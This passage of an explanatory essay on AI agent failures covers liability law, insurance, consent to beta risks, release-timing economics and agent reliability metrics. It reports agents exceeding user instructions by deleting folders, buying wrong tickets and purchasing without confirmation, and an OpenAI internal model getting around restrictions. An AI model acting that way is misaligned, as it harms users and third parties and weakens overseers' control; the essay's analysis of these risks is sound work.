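The banks have a reasonable case. They did not choose the agent, and they may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorized (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). They also have a commercial motive, because agents that move savings to the highest-interest account would make deposits more expensive for banks. In early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether the banks' policies treat customers unfairly (PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look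 at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). Lawyers who spoke to Law360 expect litigation (Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

For now, a user whose agent buys the wrong ticket can expect the agent's maker and the bank each to refer them to the other.

### Blaming the machine

Companies have sometimes tried to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, calls this "accountability laundering" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The law has begun to disallow this excuse.

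In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused to pay. It argued in effect before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, for which the airline was responsible. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault.

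In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Air Canada was the business that used the chatbot, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's maker should pay. The case was therefore not a victory for consumers over AI companies, though people often describe it that way. In the photography example, the photographer is in Air Canada's position. If the client sues for its $400, the photographer can't avoid liability by blaming the agent, and may then have no effective claim against the company that made it.

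Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was also at fault. A jury can divide the blame, as one did between a driver and a carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

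The law removes a defense without creating a new right to compensation. The photographer still has to prove negligence, a defect or a broken contract, and still faces the limits in the terms of service. Those terms don't bind the client, which never agreed to them. But American courts generally don't let people sue a stranger for purely financial losses, such as those from a late brochure.

### The new European rules

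The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Under it, an injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists the main changes. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers lost or corrupted data. It also makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise after the sale while they still control the product, for example because they failed to supply a security update.

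Claims also become easier to prove. A court may presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. Deleting a folder nobody mentioned seems to be such a malfunction. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, the court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the victim has shown that this is likely.

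ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as its manufacturer and cannot use a contract clause against the victim. The $100 and $240 limits would therefore have no effect on a valid claim. The start-up in the earlier example would count as a manufacturer, and the model's developer might also be liable as a component supplier.

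The directive still leaves out most of the losses in this section.

| The agent's error | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes |
| Deletes a photographer's work for a client | No, because the data is professional |
| Deletes a folder used for both work and home | No, because even partly professional data is outside |
| Buys a $2,000 flight for the wrong week | No, because the loss is purely financial |
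| Mails a salary list to the wrong person | Not as a breach of privacy alone, though privacy law may apply |

Even the family might not receive much. The directive covers material losses, such as the cost of restoring data, but photographs that nobody can restore may have no market value. Each country decides whether to compensate distress as well.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, which probably exempts volunteers who publish an agent like OpenClaw. It still applies to a company that builds the same code into a product it sells, or that offers software without charge in exchange for personal data it can use commercially.

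Some countries let a manufacturer escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Germany and several others are keeping this defense, while Finland plans not to allow it. The defense should rarely help the maker of an agent in beta, since a company that warns users about wrong actions can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered them.

OpenAI opened Dots to all Plus subscribers on December 2, a week before the new rules begin. Products already on the market stay under the older rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product under those rules. A substantial modification can turn an existing product into a new one, but it is unclear how large an update to an agent has to be to qualify.

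National laws were also behind schedule. In August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the remaining five had made no known public progress. Since the directive does not apply directly in a dispute between a user and a company, a victim's rights in the first months may depend heavily on where they live.

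A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue under national rules that require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the center-right thinks the EU's existing AI Act is enough. But the AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and sell AI, and it would not get the photographer's money back.

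### What insurers cover

Insurance could spread these losses across many users, but ordinary policies cover them poorly. The standard American liability policy for businesses does not count electronic data as tangible property, so it generally does not cover deleted files, an exclusion that predates AI agents. It also covers claims by other people, not the policyholder's own losses.

Insurers are now adding exclusions specific to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the American insurance industry, introduced clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for some other kinds of business policy. Insurers can choose whether to use these clauses, so a business has to read its own policy to find out whether it excludes AI.

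Some insurers do sell AI cover to businesses. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. An insurer needs some idea of how often an agent fails before it can set a price, so the shortage of public error figures probably makes cover more expensive.

### Whether a beta notice amounts to consent

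So users bear most of the cost. That could still be fair if they agreed to it, and each of them did click "accept".

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because some risks appear only in use. In 2016 he proposed 16 conditions for judging whether such an experiment is responsible. He says the organizers should have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and should contain them, expand gradually and be willing to stop. Other conditions concern the people exposed to the experiment.

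| Condition | User who accepts a beta notice | Third party |
|---|---|---|
| People are informed | Partly: they know that errors happen, but not how often | No |
| They can influence the experiment | A little, through settings and feedback | No |
| They can withdraw | Yes, though earlier errors remain | Rarely, since they may not know about the agent |
| Risks and benefits are fairly shared | Users get most of the benefits and most of the risk | They get risk and little benefit |
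| Harm is reversible, or someone compensates it | Only if there is an undo; compensation is very limited | Often only by suing the user |

One reply is that adults should be free to take risks in exchange for early access or a lower price. A user who gives the invented agent 1,040 tasks a year has about a 5 percent chance of a destructive error in that time, and an expected loss of $104. If each task saves two minutes, the user gains almost 35 hours a year. Many people would accept that trade, and it would be patronizing to stop them.

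Users can also benefit from a lower price. To cover every loss, the company would have to charge about $9 more a month. A careful user with good backups might sensibly prefer paying $20 and carrying the risk to paying $29 and subsidizing people who have no backups. Full compensation might also make some users careless.

But this works only if users know roughly what they are accepting. A notice that an agent "may make mistakes" is true of both the invented agent and one that makes a destructive error every 200 tasks, so it doesn't help users choose between them. With the second agent, the same user could expect about five such errors a year and a loss of more than $10,000. Qodo's *Research Preview* notice, for features of a coding tool, is more useful. Qodo warns that the quality of results can be low and advises against using the features for business-critical work, so users at least know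 what to avoid using them for.

The user also needs to be able to afford the loss. An expected cost of $104 a year is an average over many people who lose nothing and a few who lose thousands, and someone without savings may not recover from losing thousands. The choice also has to be the user's own. When a manager installs the agent for an employee, the employer receives the discount, but the employee has not agreed to bear the risk in exchange for it.

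None of this helps with third parties. The photographer's client never saw the notice, and the photographer had no right to accept it on the client's behalf. The same goes for the employees on a misdirected salary list. Van de Poel would have a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, because asking everyone a technology might affect would make most new technology impossible. No such body has approved any of these agents.

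People tolerate some risks that strangers impose on them without their consent. Most pedestrians, for example, tolerate the risk from passing cars, partly because drivers need a license and, in most countries, insurance that pays the people they hit. Someone can connect an agent to their mailbox without a license or insurance.

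## Choosing the release date under competition

Choosing a release date means choosing when to stop testing. Another month of tests would catch more of the errors that cost users money, but would also keep the agent from people who could already be using it. The company and its users can want different dates even if they agree on the facts, because they lose different amounts from an error and from a delay.

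### A formula for the release date

Suppose the company behind the invented agent could release it to a million users today. The remaining faults would then cost users and third parties $20 million before the company fixed them, which is ten weeks of losses at $2 million a week. More testing reduces this total, quickly at first and then more slowly, because testers tend to find the common faults early. With t weeks of further testing, the total loss is

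L0·exp(−kt)

where L0 is the $20 million and k is the speed at which testing removes losses. If k is 0.1, each week of testing removes about a tenth of whatever is left.

For each week of delay, the company loses r, mostly in revenue and customers, and society as a whole loses b, which includes the chores the agent would have done. The company bears only a share s of the losses from errors.

- The company's cost is s·L0·exp(−kt) + r·t.
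- The full cost is L0·exp(−kt) + b·t.

Another week of testing pays as long as it prevents more loss than the delay costs. For the company, that stops when s·k·L0·exp(−kt) has fallen to r, so its best date is

t = ln(s·k·L0/r)/k

With all costs counted, the best date is

t = ln(k·L0/b)/k

If either formula gives a negative number, the best date is today.

Suppose s, the company's share, is 0.1, as in the photographer's case, and r and b are both $200,000. The first week of testing would prevent nearly $2 million in losses, but the company would save only a tenth of that, slightly less than the week costs it, so it releases at once. If it counted all the losses, it would test for ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 weeks.

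| Weeks of further testing | Losses from errors | Company's cost | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.0 million | $2.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 10 | $7.4 million | $2.7 million | $9.4 million |
| 23 | $2.0 million | $4.8 million | $6.6 million |
| 40 | $0.4 million | $8.0 million | $8.4 million |

Waiting 23 weeks would make the company $2.8 million worse off and everyone together $13.4 million better off. The company could release too early without anyone there being careless, because a manager who knew these numbers and looked only at the company's accounts would release today.

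Suppose instead that a week's delay costs society $2 million. The full count becomes ln(1)/0.1, which is zero, so immediate release is right for everyone. The $2 million figure may well be more realistic for the invented agent. It comes to $2 per user per week, or only $3 per hour saved if each of 20 tasks saves two minutes. The lower figure of $200,000, or 20 cents per user, makes more sense if people can already get a similar agent elsewhere, because a delay then deprives them only of what the new agent does better, rather than everything it would have done for them.

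The two formulas give the same date when r = s·b, that is, when the company bears the same share of the cost of delay as of the cost of errors. If r is higher, the company releases too early, unless today is the best date. If r is lower, it may release too late.

A company in a hurry can also justify an earlier release by building safeguards. If b is $200,000 and the 30-day undo cuts L0 to $7.2 million, in the same proportion as it cut the invented agent's weekly losses, the best release date, counting all costs, moves from 23 weeks to about 13.

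Software engineers have used formulas of this kind since 1980, usually to minimize the developer's own costs of testing and repair. The formulas are hard to apply because nobody knows in advance how many faults remain. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed the test records of a program in which testers had found 397 faults, recalculating the best release date at regular intervals from only the faults known by then. Releasing the first time the formula indicated it would have cost 21 percent more than releasing on the best date in hindsight. Waiting for 20 more checks cut the excess to about 5 percent. The prices were illustrative and the records came from one program, so the 21 percent isn't a general figure, but it is a good reason not to release on the first favorable estimate.

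The formula also assumes that the company will release the agent at some point. If k is close to zero, more testing hardly helps, so the formula gives today as the best release date. But if the agent does more harm than good, it is better to take away some of its powers or not release it at all.

### What a rival changes

A company without rivals loses little by waiting, because most people who would have signed up this month will sign up next month. If its r is only $50,000 a week and s is still 0.1, its best release date is ln(4)/0.1, or about 14 weeks away.

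Then a rival releases a similar agent. Some of those people now connect their mail and files to the rival's product, get used to it and never come back. If this raises r to $200,000, the company's best release date moves from 14 weeks away to today, although its agent still has the same faults. Each doubling of r brings the best date forward by about seven weeks (ln 2/k), until it is today.

Rivals can also raise s, the company's share of the losses, because a user who loses files to an error can leave more easily when another agent is available. If s and r both double, the release date doesn't change. Competition therefore hastens a release only if it raises r, the cost of delay, by a larger factor than it raises s.

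Competition probably leads companies to test agents for less time before release. A company can see within days how many customers a rival has signed up, but customers can't easily see which agent deletes fewer files, because companies publish so few error figures. Better figures would make errors more expensive for the company whose agent makes them, giving it a reason to test for longer.

### Selling first and fixing later

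Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modeled a software company that can release a buggy product early and repair it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, whereas a carmaker that recalls a million cars must pay for a million repairs. A software company with a large market can therefore spend heavily on patches, which lets it release earlier, with more bugs.

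In the version published in 2006, *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a software monopolist releases a product later, and with fewer bugs, than is socially optimal. If a single company controlled the market for agents, this result would be an argument for making it release sooner, even with more bugs.

Under the simpler formulas above, a monopolist can also release too late. Suppose a week's delay costs society $2 million but costs the monopolist only $50,000, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Releasing today would be best for society, but the monopolist waits 14 weeks. The wait prevents $15 million of losses from errors but costs society almost $28 million.

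The 2003 version adds a second company. The company whose product is worth more to customers then always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the company invests more in patches. Since the monopolist released too late, at least part of this shift should be an improvement. So evidence that competition led to an earlier release does not by itself show that the release was too early.

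Agents fit this model well in one respect, which is that many run on the company's own servers, where a fix can reach every user on the same day. But a patch repairs only the product. If a word processor crashes whenever someone uses a certain font, a patch gives users back nearly everything they had lost, but if an agent deleted a folder in March, a patch in April doesn't help the person who needed it. Fixing errors after release is therefore a reasonable policy when users can undo them, but a poor one when the error is something like sending private files to the wrong person.

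### The case for releasing early

Early release makes the agent's work available sooner, and real use reveals faults that testers miss. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that testers often can't reproduce an error that a customer has found, even with identical input, because the cause lies in the customer's computer. Similarly, the size of Summer Yue's inbox triggered a failure that her small test inbox could not. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2002 that error reports from users had helped the company eliminate more than half of the errors in Office XP with a single update.

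In August and Niculescu's model, the company's testers find bugs at a fixed rate before release. After release, the rate grows with the number of users who send reports, which generally favors releasing early. But August and Niculescu also found cases where the company should release later if users report more, possibly because good reporting lets it fix the remaining bugs quickly after a late release, so it loses less by waiting.

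Such reports may help agents less than they helped Office. A program that crashes can send a report automatically, but an agent that deletes the wrong file may record the task as a success. The company then learns of the error only if the user notices and complains.

OpenAI calls its policy of learning from use "iterative deployment". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it gives three reasons for this policy: real use teaches the company about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits. OpenAI was more cautious in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because of possible malicious uses. OpenAI says it expected at the time that advanced AI would arrive in one sudden jump, which would make experience with weaker systems a poor guide. It now expects steady progress, so that each system helps it prepare for the next.

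OpenAI says it may make exceptions to this policy if future models are too risky relative to their benefits. It could give access only to trusted users, restrict where the model runs, or release the AI's outputs but not the AI itself.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post subtly pushes the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). The same concern applies to agents, because a company that delays a release only after proof of harm is in effect setting L0 to zero until the first users lose something. Uncertainty about L0 is a reason to estimate it, and a high estimate can justify more testing even if nobody has yet been harmed.

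OpenAI's best evidence for iterative deployment comes from an internal release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model acted in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, including getting around restrictions. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access.

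Tests can miss serious faults that show up in use, but a company may need only a small, closely watched group of users to find them. If a few hundred people can find a fault, releasing the agent to a million mostly increases the number of people harmed. But some faults are too rare to show up in a small group, and a wider release would reveal those sooner.

The best-known calculation in favor of early release concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND compared introducing them when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios.

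| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10 percent safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80 percent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though cars released later are much safer at release and people adopt them faster. This is partly because cars released early save some lives from the beginning. They also improve by driving, and by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than human drivers. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most.

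They didn't conclude that companies should release self-driving cars as soon as they beat the average driver. Kalra thought the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", and warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

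The calculation supports early release of an agent only if the agent is already better than what it replaces. In RAND's model, early self-driving cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers, at a time when more than 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads. An agent for mail and files replaces users who do this work slowly but usually without deleting folders they need. Nobody has shown that consumer agents make fewer destructive errors than their users do. If they make more, early release causes extra losses from the first day, and the company has to show that the time saved is worth more than those losses. Cars could also be compared with a known human death rate, but hardly anyone has counted how often people delete their own files by mistake.

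### Whether competition has changed real dates

The theory explains how competition could lead companies to release earlier. It is harder to show that this has happened, because a company that releases soon after a rival may have planned to release then anyway.

The most careful evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that scores each one for quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists knew before starting each project to predict how important it would be. Compared with projects that looked unpromising, the promising ones were about 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams, finished more than two months sooner, and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

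Two results from Hill and Stein make a good case that competition caused the hurry. First, they looked at government-funded groups whose job was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. The quality of these groups' work dropped less on important proteins. Important proteins may be harder to work out, but difficulty alone would have caused the same drop in these groups as in others. Second, in a separate survey, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Researchers who thought it was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

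Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Doing the work properly the first time would have been cheaper. AI companies may respond differently to competition, because a company that comes second can still win most of the customers, while a scientist who comes second loses much of the credit.

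No study of AI releases is nearly as good. The most direct evidence is a Financial Times report from April 2025, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but gave testers only days to evaluate its newer model o3. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI shortened testing to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

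Testimony about the motive is better evidence than timing alone, but these sources were anonymous, and other things changed in the two years between the two models. For example, OpenAI may have automated some tests or learned which ones mattered. People involved said that testing had become less thorough, which suggests that efficiency isn't the whole explanation. They worried mainly about dangerous uses such as biological weapons, so the report is weak evidence of how well OpenAI tests an agent's handling of files.

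Outside testers described the same time pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some said they now get days with a model before its release, rather than weeks. Axios mentions the race to market, but Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, blames the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them and can't insist on more time. A company with no competitors could limit testing in the same way. Both explanations may be right, since competition gives a company a reason to cut testing short and voluntary access means that nobody can stop it.

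Google's chatbot Bard is a more convincing case of a hurried announcement. Google announced it in February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out and one day before Microsoft presented its own AI search. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The timing alone doesn't prove that competition hurried Google, but it is hard to believe that Google would have chosen the same week without ChatGPT and Microsoft. The fall in its shares shows that a company can lose far more than the harm its error causes when the error is public and embarrassing, which most deleted folders are not.

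Other companies have delayed releases despite competition. In June 2024 Microsoft postponed Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen, days before its planned launch. Security researchers had criticized how it stored the pictures. Microsoft released it generally about ten months later. In November 2026 Anthropic kept Duet invitation-only even after Google had made its own agent free. Anthropic may have done this out of caution, or because it was short of computing power.

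For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees doubt that the strongest internal models can be released safely, and staff with direct knowledge of the models fear that executives will put profits first when deciding whether to release them. So far, the companies have kept these models back. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may hold back even when that costs it money, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

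This is real restraint, but it may involve less sacrifice than it seems to. A company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, and it loses fewer customers by waiting while its main rival waits too. In the formula, r stays low until one of them releases. The restraint would be more impressive if a company kept waiting after its rival had released.

The timing of a release can easily mislead people about why a company chose it. OpenAI opened Dots to all Plus subscribers 15 days after Google made its own agent free on November 17, 2026. This may have been a response to Google, but OpenAI had been widening access in steps since September, and a plan made then would fit the dates just as well.

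To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the release date OpenAI planned before Google's announcement, any later change to it, and a list of the tests OpenAI shortened or skipped to meet the new date. Companies seldom publish such records, but anyone who decides on a release can keep them. A team that writes down the planned date and the required tests before a rival acts will at least know afterwards whether the rival's action changed them.

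## Measuring how reliably an agent works

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a job and gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If any wrong step spoils the job, the agent finishes it correctly only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). To succeed nine times in ten, it would have to get about 99.5 percent of its steps right. Real agents often do better because they can notice and undo some mistakes, though not ones like permanently deleting a file. If this agent repaired half of its wrong steps in time, it would effectively get 97.5 percent of its steps right and finish 60 percent of its jobs correctly.

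Repeating a whole task has the same effect. Pass^k measures this as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. The erratic agent, which fails one time in ten on any task, has a pass^5 of only 59 percent. The measure matters to anyone who wants the same job done every week. An agent that files invoices every Friday with a 90 percent success rate has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through a year without a failure.

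A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders, as they do for the erratic agent and the patchy one, which fails only on scans.

| | Success rate | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic agent | 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is a suitable measure for a programmer who can run five attempts through automatic tests and keep one that works. It doesn't suit an agent that sends email, because the recipient would get all five attempts.

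### Consistency and robustness

The broadest attempt to measure such differences is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton University presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They define twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

Four of the measures concern consistency. For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and let p be the share of runs that succeed. The score is the mean over all tasks of

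(2p − 1)²

A task that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the formula measures repeatability, while the success rate measures correctness. The patchy agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64.

Four readers found a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation of an early preprint. The ICML version corrects it, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong. Even the corrected formula gives slightly high scores when there are few runs. A task that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the task will score 0.2 on average. The scores are therefore safest for comparing agents that had the same number of runs.

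The other consistency measures track whether the agent used the same kinds of action each time, whether it used them in the same order, and how much its costs varied. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent uses 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process and companies charge for) on a request, then 50,000 on the identical request. That makes the agent hard to budget for, even if its answers are fine.

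Robustness is the agent's success rate under disturbance divided by its undisturbed rate, so a fall from 80 percent to 72 percent gives 0.9. The researchers disturb the agent by making tools fail, changing data formats, and rewording requests. For example, "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should get the same result.

### Whether the agent knows it has failed

An agent that fails one task in ten is much easier to tolerate if it can identify which tasks it failed. Rabanser and colleagues test this ability by asking the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded.

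They check the answers in two ways. Calibration is good if tasks with 80 percent confidence succeed 80 percent of the time. Discrimination is good if the agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it got right than to those it got wrong. The Brier score combines the two. If c is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, their version of the score is

1 − the mean of (c − y)²

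Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident on each of ten tasks and gets nine right. Each success contributes 0.1², or 0.01, and the failure contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The mean is 0.09 and the score is 0.91.

This agent scored 0.91 because it was usually right and its stated confidence matched its average success rate. But it gave the same confidence every time, so its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failure. An agent that succeeded 60 percent of the time and always reported 60 percent confidence would score only 0.76. Part of any rise in the Brier score may therefore come from agents getting better at tasks rather than at recognizing their failures. Anyone deciding which results a person should check also needs the discrimination figure.

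### Why safety stays out of the average

For safety, an AI judge reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding too much. It also grades how bad each violation was, and the grades become weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those tasks)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in four tasks out of 100, three times at the lowest weight and once at the highest. The average severity is 1.75/4, or about 0.44, and the score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or about 0.98.

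The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 percent of tasks and does something catastrophic in the rest would have a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.8, averaging all four would give 0.8475, while a completely harmless agent with the same other scores would get 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any worsening of safety as a separate, hard constraint.

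This was the right decision, though the safety score is hard to interpret even by itself. The invented agent for mail and files, with one destructive error per 20,000 tasks, would score 0.99995 if it did no other harm. An agent a hundred times worse would score 0.995, and with a million users it would destroy $200 million worth of data and work every week. For a release decision, a count of violations in each severity class is more useful.

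### How 15 models did

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks from GAIA require an agent to search the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the Princeton team used the other 26.

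Every model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, using typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The researchers also renamed data fields, changed date formats and injected faults, mostly timeouts and server errors, into 20 percent of tool calls.

Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months of releases compared, but overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

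| Part of reliability | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Little | Models that could do a task still often failed to repeat it |
| Robustness | Most models already coped well with faults and new formats | Rewording a request still threw some models off |
| Predictability | Calibration, especially in Claude models | Discrimination on GAIA, which got worse in some recent models |
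| Safety | The newest models broke far fewer rules | Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to do a task and doesn't always use the same one. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The change in order may be harmless when an agent is looking things up, but it matters a great deal whether an agent makes a backup before or after deleting data.

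The weak discrimination is probably the most worrying result for consumer agents, because an agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low needs that confidence to be lower on the tasks it will fail. On τ-bench, for most models, setting aside the tasks the model was least confident about raised its success rate no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company that wants an agent to ask before consequential actions would do better to list those actions in its software than to rely on the agent's confidence.

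The high scores for handling faults may partly reflect an easy test. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30 percent chance of recovery on the first retry, 50 percent on the second and 70 percent on the third. The software injects faults into 20 percent of calls, but at those recovery rates only about 2 percent of calls would give the agent a lasting error.

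The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Its two sets of tasks cover little of what people ask agents to do. One set, τ-bench, has 26 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points. The team ran the models in its own test software, not in products such as Claude Code, and other software could give different results. The AI judge can make mistakes. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so the same models may be less consistent in ordinary use.

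They argue that their measures could have exposed the Replit and Operator failures before release. This is plausible for Operator, since a test for purchases without confirmation is easy to write, though it would catch the fault only if the fault was fairly common. Summer Yue's agent is a harder case, because an agent can be perfectly consistent over five runs on an inbox too small to reveal the fault.

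### Whether better models solve the problem

All of this would stop mattering if models became good enough to succeed every time, because an agent like that would also be perfectly consistent and would always be right to be certain.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tasks as models improve. As long as agents sometimes fail, two with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter to users, as the patchy and erratic agents do.

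More recent evidence supports the first part of the reply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The objection partly holds even for agents that sometimes fail. If an agent's average success rate is 99 percent, its pass^5 must be at least 95 percent and its outcome consistency at least 0.96, however its failures are distributed across tasks. So a success rate close to 100 percent largely ensures high consistency.

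A 99 percent success rate doesn't show how much harm an agent does in the 1 percent of tasks it fails. If a million users each give it 20 tasks a week, that is 200,000 failures. They could all be unsent drafts, or they could include thousands of deleted folders. The most capable models broke the fewest rules in the Princeton tests, so capability may well reduce harm too, but a company has to measure harm separately.

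### From a 27-hour task to a 23-minute one

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. The Princeton team considers this definition premature for agents, because people give them open-ended tasks in changing surroundings and don't yet agree on what counts as a failure. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless proposed a simple model of this kind, based on measurements by the testing organization METR.

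METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. The agent itself usually works several times faster. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026.

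An agent that fails half the time can still be useful for research, where people look at the results. Someone who lets it act on their accounts unsupervised will want it to succeed at least 99 percent of the time. Ord's model gives a rough way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete at that rate from how long a task it can complete half the time.

It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that every minute of a task, in human time, carries the same small chance of a fatal mistake. Radioactive decay follows the same mathematics, and the 50 percent horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 27-hour half-life completes half of all 27-hour tasks and a quarter of all 54-hour tasks. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

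2^(−t/h)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability q is

h × log2(1/q)

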